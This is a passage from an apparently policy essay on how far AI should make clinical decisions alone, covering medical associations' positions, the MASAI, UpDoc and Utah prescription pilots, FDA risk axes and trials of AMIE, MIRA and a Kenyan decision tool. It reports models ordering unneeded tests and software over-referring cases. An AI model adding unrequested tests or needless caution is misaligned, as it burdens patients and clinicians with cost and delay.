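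The models' plans cost an average of $314 per visit, compared with $97 for the physicians' plans. Physicians had ordered no diagnostic tests in about two thirds of the cases, and the models added tests in 45% to 79% of those cases. Instructions to save money reduced the excess but didn't remove it. The researchers wrote that the pattern "parallels human defensive medicine".

Removing the personal stake doesn't by itself produce restraint. In this study, the physicians, who had a stake, ordered less than the models. But that doesn't show that the stake made them careful, because they had also met the patients, while the models had only the notes. Some of the models' extra orders were useful, since nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed guidelines and included tests or other orders that the physician had left out. The study also estimated only what the recommendations would cost and didn't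 follow patients to see who fared better.

A developer could in principle tell a system to ignore the risk of a lawsuit and weigh only the benefits and harms to the patient. But a company that could be sued over a missed heart attack, and not over an unnecessary night in hospital, would have the same reason as the doctor to prefer admission. Defensive medicine might therefore continue if accountability moved from the doctor to the company.

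### What the medical associations ask for

The AMA's August framework, American Medical Association's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), gives physicians five enduring responsibilities:

- preserving trust through human connection, including empathy and shared decisions
- demonstrating and promoting clinical judgement
- leading the evolution of medical practice
- overseeing the responsible use of technology
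- advancing the profession, which includes training new doctors who can still judge independently

The AMA writes that it does not aim "to preserve every task physicians perform today". It wants physicians to help define which responsibilities should stay with them and which ones other staff, patients or technology can safely support. Its framework lists neither, so it would give little help to a hospital deciding whether software may renew prescriptions by itself. The AMA's companion article, *Defining the physician's role in the digital and AI era of medicine*, describes the framework as a foundation for later work, not a set of detailed instructions.

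At their annual meeting in June 2026, delegates of the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies under which AI should be an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker", according to *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*. Much of the detail concerns insurers. The AMA opposes replacing a physician's review with even semi-autonomous AI when an insurer decides whether to cover care. It wants insurers to disclose the clinical logic and data behind refusals, and it wants these tools audited regularly and again after significant changes to a model. The case for outside review is especially strong here because an insurer saves money when its software refuses a treatment. That reason doesn't show that a doctor must approve routine decisions where nobody profits from a mistake.

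The American College of Physicians, which represents internists, puts more weight on the relationship with the patient. Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026) describes the College's 2026 ethics paper, which rests on three guideposts: relationality, self-governance and competence. The College argues that AI can't be accountable to patients, appreciate a person's values over time or form a therapeutic alliance, the working bond between clinician and patient. It wants doctors to exercise their own judgement, look for bias in AI's output and protect their skills, especially during training. It also advises them to lean towards telling patients when they use AI.

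Accountability and the therapeutic alliance are different kinds of reason for keeping a physician in charge. A better chatbot might one day form something that patients experience as an alliance, and tests could show whether it helped them, but improving a chatbot's manner would not make it accountable.

The World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national medical associations, allows AI the most independence on paper. The *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care*, adopted in October 2025, accepts that AI may perform "specific, well-defined tasks" independently, "but always under human accountability". But it also defines a "physician-in-the-loop" principle, under which a licensed physician must review all AI outputs "before they shape clinical care".

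The two passages seem incompatible when applied to a clinical decision. If software adjusts a patient's insulin on its own, its output affects her care before a physician reviews it. The passages are consistent only if "independently" means that AI may do a task unaided, such as measuring a tumour on a scan, and then give the result to a doctor. On that reading, the WMA permits no autonomous AI in clinical care. If the WMA meant to permit more, it needs to say which tasks are exempt from review.

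The WMA is similarly divided about accountability. It says final responsibility for diagnosis and therapy "must always lie with the physician", but that developers, doctors and health organisations should share legal liability in proportion to their roles. These positions are compatible, because a doctor can have the last word while a developer pays for a software fault. Still, the WMA accepts part of the reply to Parsons and Rodman, since it wants companies and hospitals to answer for their share of a mistake.

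The WMA also addresses some of the conditions doctors need to have real control. It wants health organisations to run simulation exercises so that doctors can still work when AI fails, and it opposes using data about clinicians to set unrealistic performance quotas. These measures would help a busy doctor more than another rule requiring her signature.

### The profession's own interest

Doctors have an interest in the conclusion that doctors must stay in charge. Wachter, a doctor himself, told Tradeoffs that physicians have "pretty good lobbies", and that nobody really knows how to bill for care if a doctor doesn't sign the note. Requiring that signature therefore also protects doctors' income. He warned on the KFF podcast that if clinicians thought AI threatened their jobs, some would cite patient safety when their real worry was their work.

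He doubts that this describes most doctors now. He expects that AI won't replace any doctors or nurses in the next five to ten years, and says his own hospital can't hire radiologists fast enough. But doctors can keep their jobs and still lose status, pay or control over their work. In *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, Prasad says the essay made doctors angrier than he had seen them since people began calling them "providers".

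Doctors have previously overestimated how many tasks need a doctor. Wachter recalls the disbelief when nurse practitioners, nurses with advanced training, began to see patients on their own, and says most doctors now accept it. That doesn't show that software would do as well, but it is a reason to ask for evidence when doctors say only they can do something.

Self-protection doesn't fully explain why doctors want to stay in charge, because being accountable means taking the blame. However, the World Medical Association wants doctors to keep the final say while others share the liability, and a profession protecting itself would ask for the same thing. The arrangement may still be fair, because a doctor shouldn't be held liable for a defect she had no way to find.

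Parsons and Rodman's argument can be judged on its merits, and neither of them has an obvious financial reason to make it. Parsons reports no financial interest in the work, and Rodman has done unrelated work for Google. The AMA's position requires more trust because it gives physicians a "central role" in deciding which responsibilities stay with physicians. Their knowledge of the work earns them a large part in that decision, but they shouldn't settle it alone because, like AI companies, they have a stake in the outcome.

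## The case for dividing decisions according to risk

People who take the middle position would let AI make some decisions alone, leave others to clinicians, and have both contribute to the rest. They divide decisions mostly by how much harm a mistake would do.

The earlier arithmetic about review shows why the harm matters. Suppose an AI is 99% accurate, and a doctor who checks its decisions corrects half its errors and overrules one right answer in every thousand. In 10,000 decisions she corrects 50 errors and introduces about 10, which leaves about 40 fewer errors, or one for every 250 decisions she reviews. At three minutes each, 250 reviews take twelve and a half hours. Most people would spend those hours to prevent a fatal bleed, but not to prevent a patch of dry skin. A health system could therefore let AI prescribe skin creams without review, even if review would make the prescriptions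 slightly better.

### Separate roles in radiology

Pranav Rajpurkar, a computer scientist at Harvard, and Eric Topol proposed a division of this kind for radiology in *Beyond Assistance* (2025). They argue that radiologists and AI should mostly stop working on the same task together, because radiologists often ignore good advice or follow bad advice. They describe three alternatives:

- AI goes first, for example by gathering the patient's history from the records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
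- The radiologist interprets the scan first, and AI then drafts the report.
- A clinic divides the cases, so that AI reads some scans alone, a radiologist reads others alone, and some get both.

Only the last of these divides decisions by risk. The best evidence for a similar approach comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the riskier scans.

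This arrangement cut the number of readings by 44%, and screening found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the standard group. But some of the extra cancers might never have caused trouble, so the researchers' main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more, just inside the 20% margin the researchers had set for calling the new arrangement no worse. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups it correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who did not have cancer.

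MASAI is good evidence that low-risk scans can safely get less human attention. It doesn't show that they can safely go unread, because a radiologist read every scan. It also can't separate the benefit of sorting the scans from the benefit of the AI's marks, which helped radiologists read them.

Muyskens, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *When can we Kick (Some) Humans “Out of the Loop”?*, argue for removing the radiologist from one kind of scan. Their example is lumbar spinal stenosis, a narrowing in the lower spine that can press on nerves. A team in Singapore, including one of the paper's authors, built software that measures and grades the narrowing on an MRI scan. Muyskens and colleagues divide the patient's care into seven steps: the first visit, the scan, marking the anatomy, grading the narrowing, diagnosis, prognosis and the choice of treatment. They would automate the radiologist's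 part, from the scan to the diagnosis, and leave the rest to a clinician or surgeon.

They think this is permissible when three conditions hold:

1. The AI makes no more errors than human experts do.
2. An error would do patients little harm.
3. Automation would improve wellbeing a great deal, because it is faster, cheaper or more accurate.

The software did about as well as specialist radiologists at grading, and it cut the time radiologists needed for a report from ten minutes to about three. But a radiologist stayed in charge in those tests, and the developers recommended that this continue. Muyskens and colleagues present full automation as a likely future step.

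Their second condition holds mainly because the surgeon, who sees the patient and the scan before operating, could catch a false alarm. But they expect the largest gains in poor countries, where patients may wait months for a reading or never get one. Those patients are also the least likely to have a surgeon who can catch a mistake. For these patients, the case for automation rests on the shortage of doctors, not on low risk. Software that only grades narrowing would also not report a tumour in a vertebra, which a radiologist might notice.

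### Insulin doses within a clinician's limits

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes how UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, divides each patient's treatment between a clinician and software. The clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood sugar, the rule for adjusting the dose, and what should happen if blood sugar goes too high or too low. The patient reports readings, meals and symptoms by voice, text or connected meter. The software then calculates the dose from the clinician's settings and tells the patient what to take.

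UpDoc is autonomous in the narrow sense that no clinician approves each new dose. But a clinician has already made the choices that depend most on the patient, such as the target for blood sugar. A low target gives tighter control but makes a dangerous drop more likely, so a doctor might choose a higher one for a frail man who lives alone.

The FDA cleared UpDoc in December 2025 because it was substantially equivalent to an older insulin-dosing system. The company submitted studies showing that patients and clinicians could use the app safely, but no clinical study of whether patients' diabetes improved. The clearance is therefore weak evidence that UpDoc helps patients, but it shows that the FDA will accept software that adjusts doses within limits a clinician sets.

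It also isn't clear how much we can learn about generative AI from the clearance. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, notes that UpDoc advertises language models that talk to patients, but the public FDA record doesn't identify any model. MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics thinks UpDoc probably uses a language model for the conversation and fixed rules for the dose. If so, the model could not invent a dose, and its most dangerous mistake would be to record a blood sugar reading incorrectly.

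### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's pilot with Doctronic gives software more authority, because no clinician sets limits for each patient in advance. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws don't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah officials waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

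In a Utah pilot, patients whose prescriptions are running out answer an AI system's questions online. The system either sends a renewal to the pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the pilot covers 190 common medicines and excludes injections, painkillers and drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The system also can't start a new medicine or change a treatment plan.

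The pilot reduces doctors' review in three stages. According to Healthesystems, a doctor checks the renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors still review every decision, but only afterwards. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of decisions each month. Becker's Hospital Review describes the first stage as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, which would mean many more checks.

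TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results from the pilot's first five months, when doctors still reviewed the recommendations. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before agreeing to the other 9%. They thought 69% of the cases passed to them needed a doctor and that the software had been too cautious with the rest.

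These results look less reassuring when combined. Out of every 100 requests, the software recommended 72 renewals, and doctors wanted more information about 6 or 7 of them. It escalated the other 28 requests, of which about 19 needed a doctor. So about 26 requests needed more than a simple renewal, and the software identified roughly three quarters of them. If it had worked alone, the other quarter would have gone straight to the pharmacy.

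That doesn't mean one patient in fifteen would have come to harm. A doctor may ask for a blood test out of habit, and most of those tests would probably have been normal. But the doctors judged the renewals from information the software had gathered, so they could have missed anything it failed to ask about. The results also don't show what happened to the patients.

Doctronic argues that these decisions need little judgement. Its example, in a blog post quoted by Medical Economics (2026), is someone who has taken the same blood-pressure medicine for two years "and nothing has changed". But someone has to check whether anything has changed. The American College of Physicians wrote to Utah's licensing board that a refill request can be a chance to spot a worsening condition or a complication of the medicine. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who renew without an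 assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The board has a reasonable concern, but it should compare the pilot with how doctors renew prescriptions now. If a busy doctor approves a refill after glancing at a list, she may not find out what has changed either. A trial could randomly assign patients to the software or to their usual clinic, then count missed doses, side effects and hospital admissions.

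### The FDA's two axes

The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, sets out a general way to sort AI tools by risk along two axes. The first is how independently the software acts. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists its four steps: giving information without directing anyone, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The second is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause, from limited to severe.

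A tool that acts more independently doesn't always carry a higher risk of harm. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA ranks advice about whether to go to hospital with chest pain as high risk, even though the software only gives information. Advice to put hydrocortisone cream on a poison ivy rash ranks as low risk. Among autonomous tools, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, because that treatment can cause fatal bleeding.

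The FDA's examples suggest rough positions for three tools, though the agency has not placed these tools itself:

| Tool | Independence | Harm from a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Software that shows an emergency doctor a 3% risk of heart attack | Lowest: the doctor decides what to do | Severe: she may send home a patient who is having a heart attack |
| UpDoc | Second step: it directs the patient to take a dose | Severe: too much insulin can cause seizures or death |
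| Doctronic, once doctors no longer check renewals in advance | Highest: it sends the renewal to the pharmacy | Depends on the medicine and the patient |

Doctronic is the most independent of the three, but renewing a prescription for allergy tablets could still be safer than calculating an insulin dose. A blood-pressure tablet that is harmless for most people can raise potassium to dangerous levels in someone whose kidneys are failing. A regulator therefore can't place Doctronic at a single point on the second axis.

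A product's position on the axes can also change while someone is using it. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the FDA's concern that a chatbot may begin with general information and become more directive as the conversation continues. The agency is also considering whether tools for patients carry more risk than tools for clinicians, since patients are less able to spot a bad answer. According to Innolitics, the FDA would not consider an instruction less directive because it included "talk to your doctor."

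Lenz compares the two axes to the usual way of assessing devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. On this view, a more independent system is more likely to cause harm because fewer people check its work. This assumes that reviewers catch more errors than they introduce. Emanuel and colleagues deny this for the best systems, and if they are right about a particular task, full autonomy would make that task safer. The axes also leave out the benefit to patients, which Muyskens and colleagues include in their third condition.

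The FDA suggests judging whether a tool is good enough through a competency assessment modelled on how doctors train and qualify. The developer would first test the finished product on standard exercises, as a medical student sits examinations. The ten areas tested would include calculating doses, recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty and staying within the product's intended use. Sending every patient to an emergency department would also count as a failure.

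The developer would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. It might test the product on past patients' data, run it alongside doctors without affecting care, or try it with actors playing patients. Independent clinicians could judge its answers on real cases, and the riskiest products might need a trial in patients. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* reports that the agency might compare many products with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician. The median may be the right standard for patients who would otherwise see an average doctor or none, though it would be a low one for anyone who expects AI to beat the best doctors.

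Monitoring would continue after approval, as it does for practising doctors. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the company monitored the product more closely afterwards. This might be a good exchange for an acne cream, but with a stroke drug some patients would bear a serious risk so that the company could learn from their treatment.

The discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it changes no policy. The FDA took comments until 19 October 2026 and left open whether it would need new legal powers. In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), Covington, a law firm that advises device makers, thinks formal policy could be months or years away. The firm also points out that the FDA doesn't specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require. Without those requirements,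 the axes rank tools roughly but don't establish which ones may act alone.

### Licensing AI as a practitioner

Some proposals go beyond borrowing ideas from medical training and would license AI itself. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed this in JAMA in 2026, and Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has made a similar case. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would allow AI to count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA approved, cleared or authorised it.

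The FDA clears a product for a stated use, such as adjusting insulin in type 2 diabetes, but a system that can discuss almost any symptom has too many uses to clear one at a time. A licensing body could instead examine the system, require a period of supervised practice, define what it may do alone, re-examine it regularly and suspend it if it harmed patients.

The comparison with doctors fails in several ways, however. We can learn something about a new doctor from an examination partly because people who can answer hard questions about kidney disease can usually also notice that a patient is confused. An AI may pass the examination and fail at something so easy that nobody thought to test it. A company can also replace the model behind its product overnight, while a doctor changes gradually, so re-examination would have to follow each major change to the model rather than a fixed schedule.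 A fault in one widely used system could harm patients in every clinic that uses it, whereas a bad doctor harms only her own patients.

A licence wouldn't settle which decisions AI should make either. American states generally license doctors to practise medicine as a whole, and rely on specialist training, hospitals and professional caution to stop a dermatologist from performing heart surgery. AI has no such caution unless its developer builds it in, so a licence for AI would need much narrower written limits.

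### Who sets the boundary

With UpDoc, the patient's own clinician sets the limits. In MASAI, researchers chose the score at which a scan went to a second radiologist, and measured how many cancers the arrangement missed. In Utah, the state's AI office agreed on the limits with the company, which charges $4 per renewal and so earns more as the limits widen. The licensing board learned of the agreement only afterwards.

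HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state removed two drugs from Doctronic's list after the board objected. The state handled its next major pilot better. Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne treatments, met the board before the state approved the pilot, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

The boundary also depends on who the patients are. Rajiva Gupta argues in Hindustan Times for "graded autonomy" in India, with hospitals automating low-risk administration first and giving AI more clinical tasks only after testing it on Indian patients. His caution makes sense because an error that is harmless in Salt Lake City, where a patient can see a doctor next week, may be dangerous in a district where the nearest doctor is a day away.

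### Whether it creeps outward

Utah began in January with renewals of medicines a doctor had already chosen. In October, Nolla's software began writing first prescriptions, but only for eight creams and gels. HealthDay reports that the state has also approved pilots for refilling medicines for long-term conditions and for virtual pelvic floor therapy. According to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026), the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have also signed on.

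Companies have reasons to keep expanding what these tools do. Digital Health Insights reports that UpDoc's Sharif Vakili sees potential for such tools in many chronic diseases. The FDA has already authorised a plan that lets UpDoc later raise the maximum dose clinicians may set, or add doses around meals, as long as fixed rules still determine the dose. In a commentary described by TechTarget, the legal scholar Michelle Mello warns of "scope creep": once people have accepted an AI system, its maker may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than it first faced.

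This position is meant to give AI more to do as the evidence improves, but the evidence has to be strong enough for each new decision, and a small pilot can support only modest steps. A doctor will review Nolla's prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. If she finds no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by a standard statistical rule that divides three by the number of cases. After 250 cases without a serious error, it could still be as high as 1.2%. That rate is tolerable when the worst likely result is peeling skin, but far too high for a medicine that can cause a fatal bleed, so riskier drugs need much longer periods of full review.

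Later spot checks are not enough. A doctor who reviews 10% of prescriptions doesn't see about nine in ten of the faulty ones. She could still detect a common fault, but a rare and serious one might go unnoticed for months.

### Whether anyone can recognise a low-risk case

Rules such as Utah's list of 190 medicines sort decisions by type, but the risk also depends on the patient. Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* quotes Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, on patients who mention a headache or a rash when they come to renew a prescription. A clinician then has to work out whether the medicine caused the symptom. Software would have to ask the right question to learn that such a request wasn't routine.

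Deciding that a case is low-risk is therefore a prediction that can be wrong. If AI makes that prediction and then acts on it, no doctor sees the patients it wrongly labels low-risk. In Utah's early results, the software missed about a quarter of the requests that doctors thought needed more attention. Making it more cautious would catch some of these, but doctors already considered nearly a third of its referrals unnecessary, and each extra referral takes time that the pilot was meant to save.

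Mammography shows that sorting can work. Every woman has the same kind of scan, the software gives each one a score, and later diagnoses reveal which cancers the radiologists missed, so researchers could check whether low scores meant low risk. Prescription renewals are harder to sort because patients describe their own symptoms, and a patient who stops taking a medicine because of its side effects may never tell the company that renewed it. Utah would have to follow patients after their renewals, including those the software never referred to a doctor, to find out whether the cases classed as low-risk were.

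## Whether AI outperforms clinicians in real care

Most studies in which AI has outscored doctors used written cases, actors or old hospital records instead of patients. AI's lead tends to be widest on written cases and to shrink as study conditions get closer to real care. The studies used different models and tasks, so this pattern is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to assume that an AI that outscores doctors on written cases will also do so in a clinic.

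Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* cites a review which found that only 5% of studies of medical language models used data from real patients. Researchers have since published several more studies that use such data, but few measured whether patients recovered. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Science News that the further removed a test is from the setting where a system will be used, the harder it is to predict how the system will fail.

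### Written cases

The widest gap between AI and clinicians, 85.5% against 20%, comes from the test of diagnosis that King and Nori ran at Microsoft. Dominic Ng, a doctor whose posts about the test appear on the blog New Savanna (2025), complained that it "rewards finding zebras, not recognising horses". "Zebras" is doctors' slang for rare diseases. Ng pointed out that nobody had checked whether the system would stop ordering tests when it should, for example when a headache came from stress and more tests would do more harm than good.

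A set of unusual cases can't show how often a system would order unnecessary tests for ordinary patients, few of whom have a rare disease. If one headache in a thousand comes from a tumour, and a system also orders a scan for a tenth of the other patients, it scans about a hundred people without a tumour for each one it finds. Coyier's *Medical Superintelligence* quotes Microsoft's further claim that its system reached the right diagnosis more cost-effectively than the physicians did, but that result doesn't show that the system would avoid testing healthy people. In the *NEJM AI* study of care plans, which covered ordinary visits, other models' recommendations cost more than three times as much as the physicians'.

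An April 2026 paper in *Science* reports six experiments with OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before it answers, and more than a hundred physicians. According to the supplementary tables of *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, o1 scored 97% on diagnostic reasoning and the physicians scored 74%. On management (choosing tests and treatments), o1 scored 89% and the physicians scored 34%.

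Practising doctors surely don't get two thirds of their treatment decisions wrong, so the 34% probably reflects the marking method as well as the doctors' ability. If examiners give a point for every sensible step an answer mentions, a model that writes them all down will beat a doctor who leaves out the obvious ones. The experiments also used only text and covered only internal and emergency medicine. The Goh and McDuff trials, which tested both AI alone and doctors using AI, relied on written cases too.

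### Consultations with actors

Google has run several studies of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a system that questions patients by text. The studies follow the format of a practical examination for medical students, in which actors play patients and examiners mark the consultation. An actor can leave something out unless asked about it, so the consultation tests history-taking as well as reasoning.

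Tu and colleagues tested AMIE on new complaints. Saab and colleagues added images and documents that a patient might send, and Liévin and colleagues had AMIE manage illnesses over several visits. AMIE beat primary care physicians in all three studies.

| Study | Task | Physicians | Result | Model behind AMIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu, 2025 | 159 scenarios by text chat | 20 | Right diagnosis among the first three: AI 90%, physicians 76% | PaLM 2 |
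| Saab, 2026 | Text chat with skin photographs, heart tracings and documents | 19 | Right diagnosis among the first three: AI 80%, physicians 68% | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Liévin, 2026 | 100 scenarios over several visits | 21 | Appropriate plan at the first visit: AI 95%, physicians 72% | Gemini 1.5 Flash |

The physicians had to type to patients, which is how AMIE always works but is unusual for most doctors. They couldn't examine patients, hear them breathe or see them wince as they sat down. In Liévin's study, they also had no past records.

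Liévin's scenarios reflected British clinical guidelines, and AMIE could consult guidelines and drug reference books as it worked. Nature Asia reports that AMIE matched the physicians in overall management reasoning and beat them on precision and on following the guidelines, though that last score doesn't measure whether a system departs from guidelines when it should.

### Real patients' records

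One experiment in the *Science* paper used 76 cases from a real emergency room. Working from the patient's record at triage, when staff first assess a patient, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or something very close to it in 51 cases (67.1%), compared with 42 (55.3%) for physicians.

Real records have gaps and distractions that written cases usually lack, so this is better evidence than the 89% and the 97%. But nine patients is a small sample, and each percentage has a margin of error of about 11 points. A second opinion is also easier to give than a first, because someone else has already questioned the patient and written down the answers.

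In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber and colleagues (2026) gave an AI system, MIRA, more tasks to do inside a sealed copy of an electronic record system. According to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, MIRA questions the patient, orders blood tests and scans, interprets them, prescribes drugs and arranges admissions, choosing among more than 85,000 options. The cases came from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of anonymised records from a Boston hospital, and a second AI agent played the patient.

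On the 311 cases that physicians also worked through, MIRA made the right diagnosis in 87.8% and the physicians in 78.1%, a difference of about 30 cases. MIRA also requested more of the relevant procedures than the physicians did (53.5% compared with 38.3%), but still left out nearly half.

The simulated patient drew its answers from discharge summaries, which doctors write once they know what was wrong. These summaries usually leave out details that turned out not to matter, so the patient's story would have been neater than a real patient's account on arrival. The cases covered only eight diagnoses. The patients had come to an emergency department, but the ten physicians came from internal medicine, radiology and haemato-oncology (the treatment of blood disorders and cancer). Specialists in emergency medicine might have done better.

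The records may also have contained some of the diagnoses. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), which describes a competing system, claims that the software released with MIRA for preparing the cases leaves disease names visible in radiology reports. If the original test had the same fault, MIRA could sometimes have read the diagnosis instead of working it out. If the physicians saw the same reports, the fault would have raised both scores and had less effect on the gap between them.

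Jakob Kather, an oncologist at EKFZ for Digital Health in Dresden who helped develop MIRA, compares such agents to an aircraft's autopilot, which takes over routine tasks.

### AMIE in a working clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 people with urgent appointments described their problem to AMIE by text, up to five days before the visit. AMIE gave each patient a list of possible diagnoses to discuss, and the clinician they were due to see received the transcript and a summary.

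A doctor watched every conversation live, with instructions to stop it if the patient was in danger or very distressed, if AMIE might cause harm, or if the patient asked. Nobody had to stop one. The doctor added something three times, once to correct AMIE after it said the patient's past operation was still to come.

Eight weeks later, three doctors read the records of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments and settled on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE had ranked that diagnosis first for 56% of patients, placed it in its top three for 75% and included it somewhere on its list for 90%. Other doctors then compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the clinicians', without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

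AMIE therefore lost the lead it had held in the studies with actors, even though it ran on newer models. A likely reason is that the clinicians could work normally. They talked to their patients in person or by video or phone, and could examine those who came in. They also knew what the clinic could arrange, which may be why their plans were more practical.

The clinicians could read AMIE's list of diagnoses before the visit, although in 27% of the surveys they returned, they said they hadn't had the chance to read it. The study therefore didn't compare AI with clinicians working without it, and the clinicians' diagnoses might have been worse without AMIE's list.

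AMIE's accuracy may be overstated. For 52 of the 98 patients, the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement, with no test to confirm it. If a clinician had accepted a wrong suggestion from AMIE's list, it would have been counted as correct. AMIE tended to score higher for these patients, although their complaints may have been easier to diagnose.

Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone who had only a phone to type on. The volunteers were also younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients. Although none of the hundred conversations needed a safety stop, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the same rule of three that applies to Utah's prescriptions. The study is good evidence that a clinic can use AMIE under close supervision, but weak evidence about what would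 happen without a supervisor.

The study of 461 online visits that Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite is more favourable to AI. Like the Boston study, however, it compared the quality of recommendations, which does not always match how patients fare.

### The Kenyan trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a randomised trial in Kenya in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They followed patients to find out whether their treatment had worked. The trial took place at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi in the private Penda Health network. Patients there usually see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree and often has no senior colleague to ask.

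The officers' tool, AI Consult, ran OpenAI's GPT-4o in the background of the record system. It checked what officers typed and offered advice without being asked, and they could ignore any of it. A green, yellow or red signal showed how serious a problem was, and in one example from *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025), a red signal led a clinician to remove an antibiotic that the patient didn't need.

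WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes an officer named Njeri who credits the tool with catching a child's illness. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. Without the tool, she said, the child "would have just gone home."

One such case can't show how often the tool helped. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with it and 51 to work without it. Between April and July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients and followed each for 14 days. Their main measure was treatment failure, which combined several signs that a patient's care had not worked. Experts reviewed the cases.

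Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After the researchers adjusted for differences between officers and between clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the difference could easily have been due to chance.

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI but the adjusted odds were lower, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The busiest clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and only 401 to the other. The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

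The officers' notes did improve. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and found that, with AI, the odds of an appropriate recorded diagnosis were 74% higher and the odds of an appropriate recorded treatment plan were 71% higher.

The care patients received changed much less. The two groups of officers were about equally likely to use antibiotics correctly, to prescribe malaria drugs wrongly, and to diagnose high blood pressure or malnutrition. The title of a statement from the trial's British partners, NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), overstates the results for these conditions, where the records of decisions improved more clearly than the decisions did. The AI group did spend about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics, a saving larger than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

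Six patients died during the trial and 27 other serious events involved a hospital stay, but the reviewers didn't attribute any of these to the tool. The trial had too few such events to show whether AI made them more or less common.

The trial can't show whether AI should act alone, because it compared officers who had AI with officers who didn't. Supporters of autonomous AI can point out that officers left much of its advice unused. In a sample of 1,000 red alerts, experts judged 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The experts thought most of the officers' responses to the alerts were unjustified.

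However, the experts considered 4% of those alerts unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. If software had acted on all 1,000, about 40 patients would have received questionable care. Nobody knows whether the benefits to the other patients would have outweighed that.

### Why better care on paper may not help patients

Ranji, a hospital physician in San Francisco, uses the Kenyan result to question whether AI that does better at clinical tasks will give better care. He relies on researcher Avedis Donabedian's long-standing scheme, which divides the quality of care into structures (such as staff and equipment), processes (what clinicians do, such as ordering a test or following a guideline) and outcomes (what happens to patients).

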